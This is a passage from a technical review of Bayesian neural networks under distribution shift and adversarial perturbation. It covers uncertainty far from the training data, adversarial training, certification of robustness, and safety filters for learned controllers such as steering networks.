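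Bortolussi and colleagues plotted this slope for their two-input problem, on and off the line containing the data. The GP's slope was zero on the line and nonzero elsewhere, and it was larger when the model assumed less noise. The ordinary network had a substantially larger slope than the GP or the BNN throughout the plane. This is some evidence that the advantage extends off the manifold, but it comes from one small problem, and no theorem supports it.

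A model can fit its training data perfectly and still be wrong about other inputs. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) illustrates this with a model that allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one function, the model is certain about every input, however far from the data. Bayesian inference has worked correctly, and the certainty comes from the prior, which allowed only those two functions. If the correct output follows a third function outside the training data, the model's predictions there will be wrong despite its certainty.

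### Distance-based kernels and ReLU kernels

To find out whether exact Bayesian inference makes a network uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, D'Angelo and Henning studied the GPs that very wide networks converge to. The posterior variance of a GP at a new input $x$ is

$$K(x,x) - K(x,X)\big(K(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}K(X,x)$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the training data reduce it. With a Gaussian kernel, the covariance between $x$ and every training image approaches zero as $x$ moves away from the training data, so the second term does too. The variance then returns to its prior value, and the prediction returns to the prior mean, which is usually zero.

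An infinitely wide ReLU network has a different kernel. With one hidden layer and no bias terms, the prior correlation between the outputs at two inputs depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\rho(\theta) = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Two inputs in the same direction have a correlation of 1 however far apart they are. Suppose the data are free of noise and a training image has a steering angle of 0.3. An image with every pixel twice as bright lies in the same direction, so the model predicts 0.6 with no uncertainty. (With bias terms, some uncertainty remains.) If pixel values are never negative, no two images are more than 90 degrees apart, and the correlation at 90 degrees is still 0.32. A single training image therefore removes at least 10% of the prior variance at every possible image, including images unrelated to driving.

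D'Angelo and Henning computed the uncertainty exactly for several kernels on points drawn from two Gaussian clusters. With the kernels of common architectures, the uncertainty did not reflect where the data lay. Finite networks sampled by HMC gave results consistent with those of their infinite-width versions, so poor approximation of the posterior does not explain this. Networks with cosine or bell-shaped units have kernels similar to the Gaussian kernel, so the choice of units gives a designer some control over behaviour far from the data.

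That control may involve a trade-off, since D'Angelo and Henning argue that prior knowledge which improves generalisation usually applies to all inputs, so it can also lower the uncertainty on unfamiliar ones. For example, a prior might require the steering to reverse when the image is mirrored. A controller with this prior can learn about left bends from right bends, but it will also be confident on a mirrored road where traffic keeps to the other side.

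### Confidence that grows with distance

Ordinary ReLU classifiers almost always give high confidence far from the training data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor $t$, it eventually stays within one piece, and every class's score then changes linearly with $t$, even though there is no training data there. Suppose there are two classes and the leading score exceeds the other by $0.5t$. The leading class's probability is then $1/(1+e^{-0.5t})$, which is 62% at $t = 1$, 99.3% at $t = 10$ and 99.995% at $t = 20$.

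A distribution over the weights limits this effect. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed Gaussian distributions over the weights and found that a distribution over only the last layer, which takes less compute, is enough. This works because the sampled networks also disagree more about the scores as $t$ grows. In the example, suppose the leading class's gain per unit of $t$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 across the sampled networks. When $t$ is large enough, each network is almost certain of one class, so the averaged probability is close to the share of networks that favour the leading class, which is 97.7%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be 84%.

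A confidence limit of 97.7% is still too high to trigger most alarms. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) acknowledge that finite Bayesian ReLU networks can remain overconfident far from the data. The variance of their output grows with the square of the distance, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the leading class's advantage. They add infinitely many more ReLU features as a Gaussian process, which makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then outgrows the advantage, and with two classes the probability approaches 50%. A designer can add this extension to a trained network with little extra computation and without affecting its predictions near the data.

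A classifier can also avoid overconfidence far from the training data without a posterior. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary classifier and proves that, in a ReLU network, this class dominates the original ones at such distances.

These theorems matter less for cameras than for other sensors. Pixel values have a limited range, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that a bounded input rules out arbitrarily high confidence. A faulty speed or distance sensor may report an enormous number. A ReLU policy that outputs a steering angle has no softmax to limit its output, so the angle can grow in proportion to the faulty reading. Averaging over sampled networks does not prevent this if the mean also grows. The networks'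 disagreement also grows, which could trigger an alarm, but clipping each reading to its physically possible range is simpler.

### Weights that the training data never constrain

Inputs near the training data can also cause problems. Izmailov and colleagues studied covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same. Their explanation starts with the always-black pixels described earlier, whose weights keep their prior spread. They prove that weights also keep their prior spread along any direction in which all training inputs have the same value. In a convolutional network, this applies to directions within the small patches that the filters cover.

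When the input changes in such a direction, each sampled network multiplies the change by a random weight. Suppose there are 600 unconstrained directions and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the value Izmailov and colleagues used in their main tests with a Gaussian prior. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction shifts the input to each hidden unit by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{600} \approx 2.4$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the shift has a standard deviation of about 0.24.

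Izmailov and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the weights, brightening a black pixel enough makes a sampled network's predicted class depend only on its weights, not on the digit in the image. Averaging the predictions of such networks therefore cannot recover the correct digit.

A small adversarial perturbation can move an input off the data manifold in the same directions as covariate shift. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions hold 95% of the variance, so a random perturbation has about 90% of its length in the other 631. The cancellation theorem and the failures under covariate shift therefore concern largely the same directions, but at different distances from the manifold. Close to the manifold, the mean output barely moves, while further out the random weights can dominate it. Either can happen with a perturbation of size ε, depending on the prior and the number of pixels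 changed.

The experiments compared BNNs sampled by HMC with MAP training and with deep ensembles of ten networks. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, a BNN was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than MAP on clean CIFAR-10 images. On heavily pixelated versions, which people could still recognise, the BNN was 44% accurate and MAP was 69% accurate. On MNIST images with added fog or brightness, a convolutional BNN with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90%. When the test images were photographs of house numbers instead of handwritten digits, BNNs scored nearly 20 points below MAP.

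The next table gives accuracy in percent for a fully connected network on MNIST.

| Test images | MAP | VI | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Added brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

HMC comes closest to the exact posterior, but it has the lowest accuracy on every kind of altered image except those with a stripe. Although better inference made attacks easier to detect from uncertainty, here it makes the predictions worse.

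VI does better because it approximates the posterior crudely. In the two-pixel camera, where both pixels always have the same brightness, the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so the exact posterior leaves the difference with its full prior spread. VI gives each weight an independent Gaussian, so it can keep the sum precise only by making both Gaussians narrow, which also narrows the difference. This accidental narrowing doesn't occur for a pixel that is always black, because VI can represent a single unconstrained weight exactly. Deep ensembles avoid most of the problem because each member is roughly a MAP solution.

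The same mechanism can reduce accuracy when training data are scarce, because a few images leave most directions unconstrained. With 50 MNIST images, MAP reached 66.4% accuracy and HMC reached 53.4%. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%. The gap at small sample sizes matters for robots that learn from a few minutes of data.

Bayesian averaging still beats MAP under some shifts. In one experiment, ten pixels revealed the label during training but not afterwards. The convolutional BNN reached 64.3% accuracy, compared with 48.6% for MAP and 73.0% for the ensemble. BNNs trained on CIFAR-10 also beat MAP on a similar set of photographs from another source, but again lost to the ensemble.

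### A prior that matches the data

Izmailov and colleagues propose to fix the problem by changing the prior on the first layer's weights to

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ here is a small positive constant, not the size of a perturbation. In a direction where the inputs never vary, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing and the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. The weights there stay close to zero, much as in MAP training. For convolutional networks, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches.

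With this prior, BNNs became competitive with deep ensembles for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional one on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest for noise and for images from a different source. But the CIFAR-10 network still did worse than MAP on images with altered contrast, and the convolutional network on MNIST improved little. The prior also did not help in the test where ten pixels revealed the label, because those pixels vary a lot in the training data and so get large weights.

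The prior improves accuracy by removing uncertainty. If every sampled network gives an input direction almost no weight, changing the image along that direction neither changes the networks' outputs nor makes them disagree. This is right if the change is harmless noise, but disagreement would be more useful if the change signals a scene that the controller cannot handle. A designer has to choose between the two behaviours for each unused direction, and the training data don't show which is better.

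### Calibration under shift

A model's confidence can become miscalibrated when the mix of inputs changes, even if its output for each input stays the same. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident about every frame, and is right on 95% of clear frames and 45% of foggy ones. If 10% of frames are foggy, its overall accuracy is 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated. If half the frames are foggy, its accuracy drops to 70% while its confidence stays at 90%. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the usual training losses control uncertainty only on the training distribution, unless the designer also trains on out-of-distribution examples.

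Ensembles seem to hold up better than single networks. Izmailov and colleagues cite *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) as evidence that deep ensembles are much better than MAP at making predictions on shifted inputs and at detecting them. They found the same pattern in their own tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On average, HMC networks with standard priors had lower calibration error than MAP and gave the correct class a higher probability, but they did much worse than deep ensembles on both measures under strong corruption. With the strongest pixelation and impulse noise, they did worse than MAP on both. BNNs matched the ensembles only with the prior based on the data's covariance.

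High uncertainty on every altered image would also be a problem, because a car that stops when its controller is uncertain would then stop whenever there was a little sensor noise. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good model should not be highly uncertain about an image that is slightly unusual but still easy to recognise.

### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

When there is no attacker, Bayesian uncertainty can be very good at spotting unfamiliar images. Feng and colleagues gave networks trained on MNIST equal numbers of digits and pictures of clothing, counted every answer on clothing as wrong, and rejected the most uncertain images first. All four Bayesian methods had an average selective accuracy of about 84%, close to the 84.7% of an ideal detector.

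They then altered only the unfamiliar images, using PGD to lower the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. They used the same values of ε as in their other attacks. The table gives average selective accuracy in percent, with the score before the attack first.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | HMC | VI | Dropout | Function-space VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and clothing | 83.9 → 47.2 | 83.9 → 18.0 | 83.9 → 20.0 | 84.1 → 15.5 |
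| Fashion-MNIST and digits | 77.6 → 45.1 | 75.3 → 16.8 | 77.1 → 21.4 | 76.8 → 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | not run | 79.2 → 15.3 | 77.5 → 15.3 | 80.5 → 15.2 |

On CIFAR-10 all three methods fell to about 15.3%, the lowest score a detector can get. The networks assigned lower uncertainty to altered house numbers than to the ordinary photographs they were trained to classify, so they would have rejected the photographs first. HMC again did best but was still slightly worse than random rejection.

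The attacker's task is easy because any confident answer counts as a success. A picture of a shoe has no correct digit, so the attack can push it towards whichever of the ten digits is closest. The cancellation theorem doesn't rule this out, because the shoe is not on the manifold of digits.

The FGSM results were again misleading, with selective accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 73% and 78%. Feng and colleagues did not vary the attack strength on unfamiliar images, and ε = 0.3 on MNIST is large, so their results do not show how small a change would be enough.

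An unfamiliar obstacle might normally raise the uncertainty and make a car brake, as in the driving experiments with parked vehicles. With this attack, someone who can slightly alter the camera image could keep the uncertainty low without having to choose a particular wrong steering angle. The car would then rely on its averaged steering command in a scene where nothing in its training makes that command reliable.

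### Controllers that drift away from their training data

Unlike a classifier, a controller can cause itself to encounter unfamiliar inputs through its own errors. Suppose a steering network makes a serious mistake on one familiar frame in 1,000, and the car cannot recover because the training data contain no examples of recovery. In 1,000 frames, or 33 seconds of driving, the car has a 63% chance of at least one such mistake, and on average it spends 37% of those frames off course.

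The controller's behaviour far from the training data affects what it does after a mistake. A GP with a Gaussian kernel and a prior mean of zero steers less as the images become less familiar. For example, a car might be travelling at 20 metres a second through a bend with a radius of 100 metres. If the steering command falls to 61% of the correct value, as it does one length-scale from the data, the car is about 0.8 metres off its path after one second. If the command falls to zero, the car goes straight and is 2 metres off. As the car leaves the lane, the images become even less familiar and the command shrinks further.

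A prior mean of zero is mathematically convenient, but zero may not be a safe action. A drone with zero thrust, for example, falls. One remedy is to have the GP learn only a correction to a simple conventional controller. Far from the training data, the correction shrinks towards zero and the system relies on the conventional controller, which is safe only if that controller can handle the situation.

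A ReLU policy tends to extend its last linear trend instead. This may be better when the input is the car's distance from the lane centre, because the car should steer back more firmly the further it has drifted, but it is dangerous when the input is a faulty reading. Without data from the unfamiliar states, Bayesian inference cannot be used to decide which prior suits the task.

A planner can also choose actions that take it outside its training data. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe how an agent that learns from a dynamics model exploits the model's errors. Because the agent looks for actions with high predicted reward, it favours states where those errors make the prediction too high. An optimiser finds the model's mistakes, as in a gradient-based attack, but here the sensors are accurate and nobody intends harm.

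Their analysis bounds the gap between the predicted and the real reward. The bound grows with the length of the plan and with the dynamics model's largest error in the region where the planner uses it. Planning only a few steps ahead could reduce the gap, but the planner might then miss long-term consequences. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead limit the uncertainty at each simulated step, which confines the planner to a region where the networks largely agree. The real error is unknown in practice, so the method works only if the uncertainty is high wherever the error is large. In an example where they could measure both, they found that both were low near the training data and high away from it. They expect this to hold generally if the networks are large enough to represent the real dynamics.

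With no attacker, this use of uncertainty also improves as the robot collects data. Data from near the edge of the permitted region makes the ensemble's predictions there more similar, which expands the region in which the planner may rely on the model.

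## What gives protection against worst-case perturbations, and what does uncertainty add?

Two approaches target worst-case perturbations directly. Adversarial training fits the network to attacked inputs, and certification proves a limit on the effect of any attack within ε. Neither requires a posterior, but both have Bayesian versions, which can be used to test whether uncertainty about the weights still helps once a model has one of these defences.

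### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner step searches for the most harmful perturbation $\delta$ of each training image, usually with PGD. The outer step changes the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image.

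If the steering output is a weighted sum of the pixels, the inner problem can be solved exactly. An error of $e$ on the clean image grows to $|e| + \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$ under the worst perturbation. Training on this larger error shrinks the weights that an attacker can exploit, including those in directions in which clean images do not vary. A BNN leaves the weights in those directions free to vary and relies on averaging to cancel their effect.

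Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per image takes about eleven times as many passes through the network as ordinary training. It doesn't guarantee robustness, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation. Training on a one-step attack takes less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that the resulting network can resist that attack and still fail under PGD.

### Bayesian versions of adversarial training

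Adv-BNN, the adversarially trained BNN that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, lost much of its reported advantage under a better attack, as described earlier.

Bayesian Adversarial Learning, which Ye and Zhu proposed in the same year, alternates between sampling network weights and sampling attacked data. It draws weights with probability proportional to $e^{-L}p(\theta)$, which favours a low loss on the attacked data, and draws attacked data with probability proportional to $e^{L-\alpha c}$, which favours a high loss at a low perturbation cost $c$. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* proves that no joint distribution is consistent with both, because the loss would have to enter it with opposite signs. The procedure therefore does not sample from a posterior, though it may still produce robust networks.

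The unified framework replaces the single worst attack with a probability distribution over attacks. During training, the likelihood of a label is the probability that the network gives it, averaged over that distribution. Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case in which all the probability is on the worst attack and each weight has a single value rather than a distribution.

Averaging over attacks makes the objective more lenient than a worst-case one. If 1% of the assumed attacks always fool the network and the rest never do, the likelihood is 0.99 and the loss is 0.01, although an attacker who knows the weakness succeeds every time. In practice, the framework averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which is stricter. If the network assigns the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under two equally likely attacks, this change raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20.

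The experiments used MNIST and perturbations with a Euclidean (L2) norm of up to 2, or about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly. All the networks were Bayesian and trained by variational inference. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Defence | No attack | One-step | PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 32 | 6 | 53 | 89 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87 | 44 | 14 | 60 | 79 |
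| One-step attacks with random noise | 96 | 81 | 67 | 84 | 93 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97 | 86 | 70 | 87 | 94 |
| Attacks from a learned network | 96 | 81 | 60 | 83 | 93 |
| Inferring the clean image | 89 | 83 | 81 | 84 | 88 |

PGD+ does less damage than PGD here because its second stage raises the model's uncertainty, whereas the second stage in Feng and colleagues' version lowers it.

The standard adversarial training in this comparison is a weak baseline because it used one-step attacks. The resulting network had 14% accuracy under PGD, a failure that Mądry and colleagues had described. Adding random noise to the same kind of attack during training raised accuracy to 67%, perhaps because the network could no longer adapt to one predictable perturbation. A network trained on PGD attacks would have been a fairer baseline.

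The defended networks were also badly overconfident when they were wrong. Under PGD, the mixture-trained network had an average log loss of 2.88, which is worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving each of the ten digits an equal probability. An alarm based on this network's confidence could therefore miss many of the remaining errors.

Controllers have continuous outputs, so the regression results are more relevant to them. On a wine-quality data set, PGD raised the typical error of the undefended network from 0.75 to 15.2. The error under attack was 6.5 with standard adversarial training and 1.1 with the mixture. On California house prices, however, the mixture did worse under PGD than no defence, with an error of 0.52 compared with 0.43.

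The last row of the MNIST table comes from a defence that works at prediction time. It treats each of 100 random training images as a possible original, weights it by how likely an attacker would be to turn it into the observed image, and averages the predictions for these images. It was the most accurate under PGD, but it took 2.5 seconds per image instead of 1.6 milliseconds, far longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames from a car's camera. The defence draws its training images and network weights at random, so an attack that follows the gradient of one draw would make it look more robust than it is.

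These results are evidence about the effect of modelling uncertainty about the attacker. They do not show whether uncertainty about the weights helped, because all the networks were Bayesian, and testing that would require giving the same training to a network with fixed weights. Training on the mixture took 4.7 milliseconds per batch, compared with 2.5.

### Two meanings of robustness for a BNN

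A certificate covers every input in a set $T$, such as all images within ε of a given one, and requires the output to stay in a set $S$ of acceptable outputs. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two properties that a BNN might have. Probabilistic robustness is the share of the posterior whose networks are safe on the whole of $T$:

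$$P_{\text{safe}} = \mathrm{Prob}_{w}\big(f^w(x)\in S \ \text{ for all } x \in T\big)$$

Decision robustness means that the decision based on the averaged prediction is acceptable for every input in $T$.

Decision robustness and a high $P_{\text{safe}}$ do not imply each other. In the two-pixel camera, the networks $s+2t$ and $s-2t$ both steer wrong by 0.2 when an image moves 0.1 off the line. If the tolerance is 0.1, neither network is safe and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero, yet their average is exactly right. Now suppose 90% of the networks steer perfectly on every input and the other 10% steer too far left by 2. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.9, but the average is wrong by 0.2. Decision robustness is the right measure for a controller that steers by the average, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the right one for a controller that draws a single network and keeps it.

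### From boxes of weights to a lower bound

To find a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, Wicker and colleagues look for regions of weight space in which every network is safe:

1. Draw a setting of the weights from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by allowing each weight to vary by a fixed margin.
3. Calculate a range that contains the output of every network in the box on every input in $T$.
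4. If the whole range lies in $S$, count the box as safe.
5. Add up the posterior probabilities of the safe boxes, taking care not to count overlaps twice.

The third step, called bound propagation, works through the network one layer at a time. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.36 and 0.66. With the weight fixed at 0.5, the range would be 0.45 to 0.55, a third as wide. Uncertainty about the weights therefore loosens the bounds, and this effect accumulates from layer to layer.

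Decision robustness uses the same boxes but does not require each one to be safe. Suppose the boxes hold 90% of the posterior and every network in them gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.7. Even if the networks in the remaining 10% give it zero probability, the average is at least 0.63, so no input in $T$ can change the decision.

For HMC, the method treats the sampled networks as the whole posterior. Each sample is a box of zero width, so the ranges are tighter, but the certificate covers only those samples.

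### What the certificates cover so far

The most complete example is a system of 40 small BNNs that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has one hidden layer of 125 units. Wicker and colleagues divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million boxes and reported that $P_{\text{safe}}$ was above 0.98 in 74.0% of them and below 0.05 in 20.6%. The system's accuracy was 92%, so ordinary testing would have made it look much safer. The calculation took 61 hours on a parallel machine.

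However, the printed settings cannot produce these rates. The boxes extended 2.5 standard deviations to either side of the sampled weights. Even a box centred on the posterior mean would contain each weight with a probability of only 98.8%. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs has 1,255 weights, so such a box holds less than a millionth of the posterior probability. The five boxes therefore cannot hold a total of 0.98. To do so, they would have to extend about 4.3 standard deviations, which would make the output ranges much wider. The code may use wider boxes or calculate their probability differently, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the rates are weak evidence of safety.

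The same problem affects the results on images, where the networks have many more weights. On MNIST, a network with 128 hidden units reportedly still classified an average image correctly under perturbations up to ε = 0.075. A convolutional BNN with 471,000 weights, tested on two classes of traffic sign, was certified on 53.8% of 250 test images at ε = 2/255.

Both networks had been trained with a robust likelihood, which some of the same researchers proposed in 2021. It uses bound propagation to include the worst-case perturbation within ε in the likelihood, so that the posterior favours robust weights. On traffic signs, the robust likelihood reduced accuracy from 98% to 72%, but without it the method could not certify any images.

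Certificates can also guarantee that a model stays uncertain. Wicker and colleagues report that when they showed the MNIST network pictures of clothing, no perturbation up to ε = 0.06 could push its confidence above 40%, but they could guarantee nothing at ε = 0.10. On traffic signs, they certified uncertainty for 398 of 400 random-noise images. Such a certificate means little unless the network is also accurate on familiar images, because a network that always gives both classes 50% would be certified on every input.

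*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the paper, used different experiments. On MNIST, networks trained with the standard likelihood had low certified values of $P_{\text{safe}}$ even at ε = 0.001. With the robust likelihood, the bounds were still informative at ε = 0.1. The method also gave useful bounds for chest X-rays of 128 by 128 pixels, but the bounds weakened as resolution increased.

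A network that classified three types of traffic sign with 96% accuracy had useful certificates only up to ε = 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image. The smallest possible change to a pixel in such an image is one full grey level, so the certificates don't rule out any attack on the digital image.

Training against the worst case made these networks certifiable, which a posterior alone did not do. The kind of posterior may matter, since HMC had higher certified bounds on decision robustness than VI in the 2023 collision-avoidance tests. But neither version of the paper compares a BNN with a fixed-weight network trained against the same worst case.

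### Certifying that a plan reaches its goal

Certificates for a planner's dynamics model have to cover many steps. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) extend the backward calculation described earlier, which bounds the probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state. They now also use it to choose the policy. In each small region of states, the method tries 100 actions and keeps the one with the highest estimated chance of success.

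The test used a simulated puck that has to move around obstacles. The puck's state consists of two positions and two velocities. The table compares the policy learned from rewards with the one chosen for its certificate.

| Obstacle layout | Simulated runs that succeed | Average certified probability | States with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 79% → 94% | 0.21 → 0.79 | 64% → 81% |
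| Three obstacles | 81% → 94% | 0.19 → 0.60 | 48% → 62% |
| Zigzag | 82% → 100% | 0.19 → 0.71 | 19% → 91% |

Choosing actions based on their certificates improved the actual success rate as well as the bound. Certification took about 6 hours on 90 processor cores, and choosing the actions took 8 hours. The number of regions also multiplies with each added state variable. Dividing each variable into ten parts gives 10,000 regions for four variables and 100 million for eight.

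The absolute values of the bounds need some caution. The method allows for noise by multiplying the bound by 0.99 for each state variable at each step. With four variables, a state ten steps from the goal can have a bound of at most 0.67, but the certified states in the first layout have an average bound of 0.98. The experiments therefore seem to have made a smaller allowance for noise than the printed formula requires.

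Greater epistemic uncertainty in the dynamics model lowers the certificate. For the learned policy in the first layout, the average bound was 0.21 with a dynamics model fitted by HMC and 0.40 with one fitted by VI. The VI model had five to ten times less epistemic uncertainty, and Wicker and colleagues note that VI tends to understate it. Overconfidence in the model can therefore raise the certificate.

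The calculation also draws new weights at every step. As with ensembles, this can understate an error that persists along the whole path. Like the earlier version, the calculation does not cover false readings.

### Training policies against false readings

Zhang and colleagues' bound on the lost reward is smaller when false readings change the policy's action probabilities less. Their regularised training therefore penalises such changes within the permitted set of readings. This is the counterpart of adversarial training for a policy, but it targets the change in the action at a single step rather than the eventual loss of reward.

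Their learned adversary addresses the longer-term effects. Training alternates between improving the adversary against the current policy and improving the policy against the current adversary. This requires solving a second reinforcement learning problem, and the resulting policy has no guarantee against adversaries that did not arise in training. Neither method needs a posterior over weights.

The robot experiments by Curi and colleagues suggest that an uncertainty-aware model is no substitute for such an adversary, although the experiments used disturbing forces rather than false readings.

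### Smoothing with a certified return

Policy smoothing provides a guarantee without any analysis of the network's weights. The controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before it chooses an action. Suppose that, without an attack, an episode earns a return of at least $C$ with probability $p$. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, use an earlier result that, under any attack of total size $\tau$, the probability is still at least

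$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. If success pays 100, failure pays nothing and $p$ is 0.95, the certified return is 74 for $\tau = \sigma$, 36 for $\tau = 2\sigma$ and 9 for $\tau = 3\sigma$.

The designer estimates $p$ by running many episodes and subtracting a margin for chance from the observed success rate. With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043, so the designer could claim at most 0.957 even if the policy succeeded in every episode.

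The size $\tau$ is the square root of the sum of the squared perturbations over the whole episode. For a controller with four sensors, an error of 0.01 in every reading for 200 steps gives $\tau = 0.28$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the certified return in the example is then 59.

Changes to camera images use up the allowance much faster. Changing each of 3,072 pixels by one grey level in a single frame gives $\tau = 0.22$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this lowers the certified return to 30, and the same change in 30 successive frames lowers it to almost zero. The attack that ruined the Pong policy changed no pixel by more than one grey level, so the guarantee, though valid, may not cover attacks known to work on image-based controllers.

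Adding more noise certifies the policy against larger perturbations but makes it perform worse. Earlier methods train the policy with the same noise it will face in use. Wang and colleagues also train it to tolerate larger perturbations at each step, because the loss over an episode builds up from errors at single steps. This extra objective can distort the network's estimates of future reward, so they train a second network in the ordinary way and have the first imitate its actions. They report up to twice the certified return of earlier methods. Their method is for policies that choose among a fixed set of actions, so it does not directly apply to a continuous steering angle.

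Smoothing has a Bayesian interpretation. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* treats the clean input as unknown, assumes that every input was equally likely beforehand and models the attack as Gaussian noise. The possible clean inputs then follow a Gaussian distribution around the observed one, and averaging the predictions over them is the same as smoothing. This uncertainty is about the input, so the network can have a single set of weights.

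### Safety filters at run time

A runtime safety filter checks each action before the controller carries it out and replaces any that could lead to an unrecoverable state. For example, in the system $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$, with the control $u_t$ limited to between $-1$ and $1$, once $x_t$ is above 5 it keeps growing even with $u_t = -1$. The filter must therefore keep the next state at or below 5, so it allows $u_t = 0$ only while $x_t$ is at most about 4.17.

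This calculation can use uncertainty about the system directly. If the growth factor could be anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3, the filter has to be designed for 1.3, which lowers the highest recoverable state from 5 to 3.33. The filter then keeps the system safe for every factor in that range, but it intervenes much earlier. The filter that Frauenknecht and colleagues trained in 2026 applies a similar idea by blocking actions that lead into uncertain states.

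A posterior over policies can also serve as a set of candidates to filter. Wicker and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Lechner and colleagues that finds weights for which a BNN policy stays safe indefinitely and removes the rest from the posterior. The guarantee comes from the safety check, which requires known dynamics without noise.

A false reading can still make a filter fail. In the example with a growth factor of 1.2, suppose the true state is 4.6 but the sensor reports 4.1. The filter allows the controller to do nothing, the state rises to 5.52, and full control can no longer bring it back. Modelling uncertainty about the dynamics doesn't help if the false reading resembles the training data. To cover sensor errors of up to 0.5, the filter has to check the action for every true state within 0.5 of the reading, so it must intervene at any reading above 3.67.
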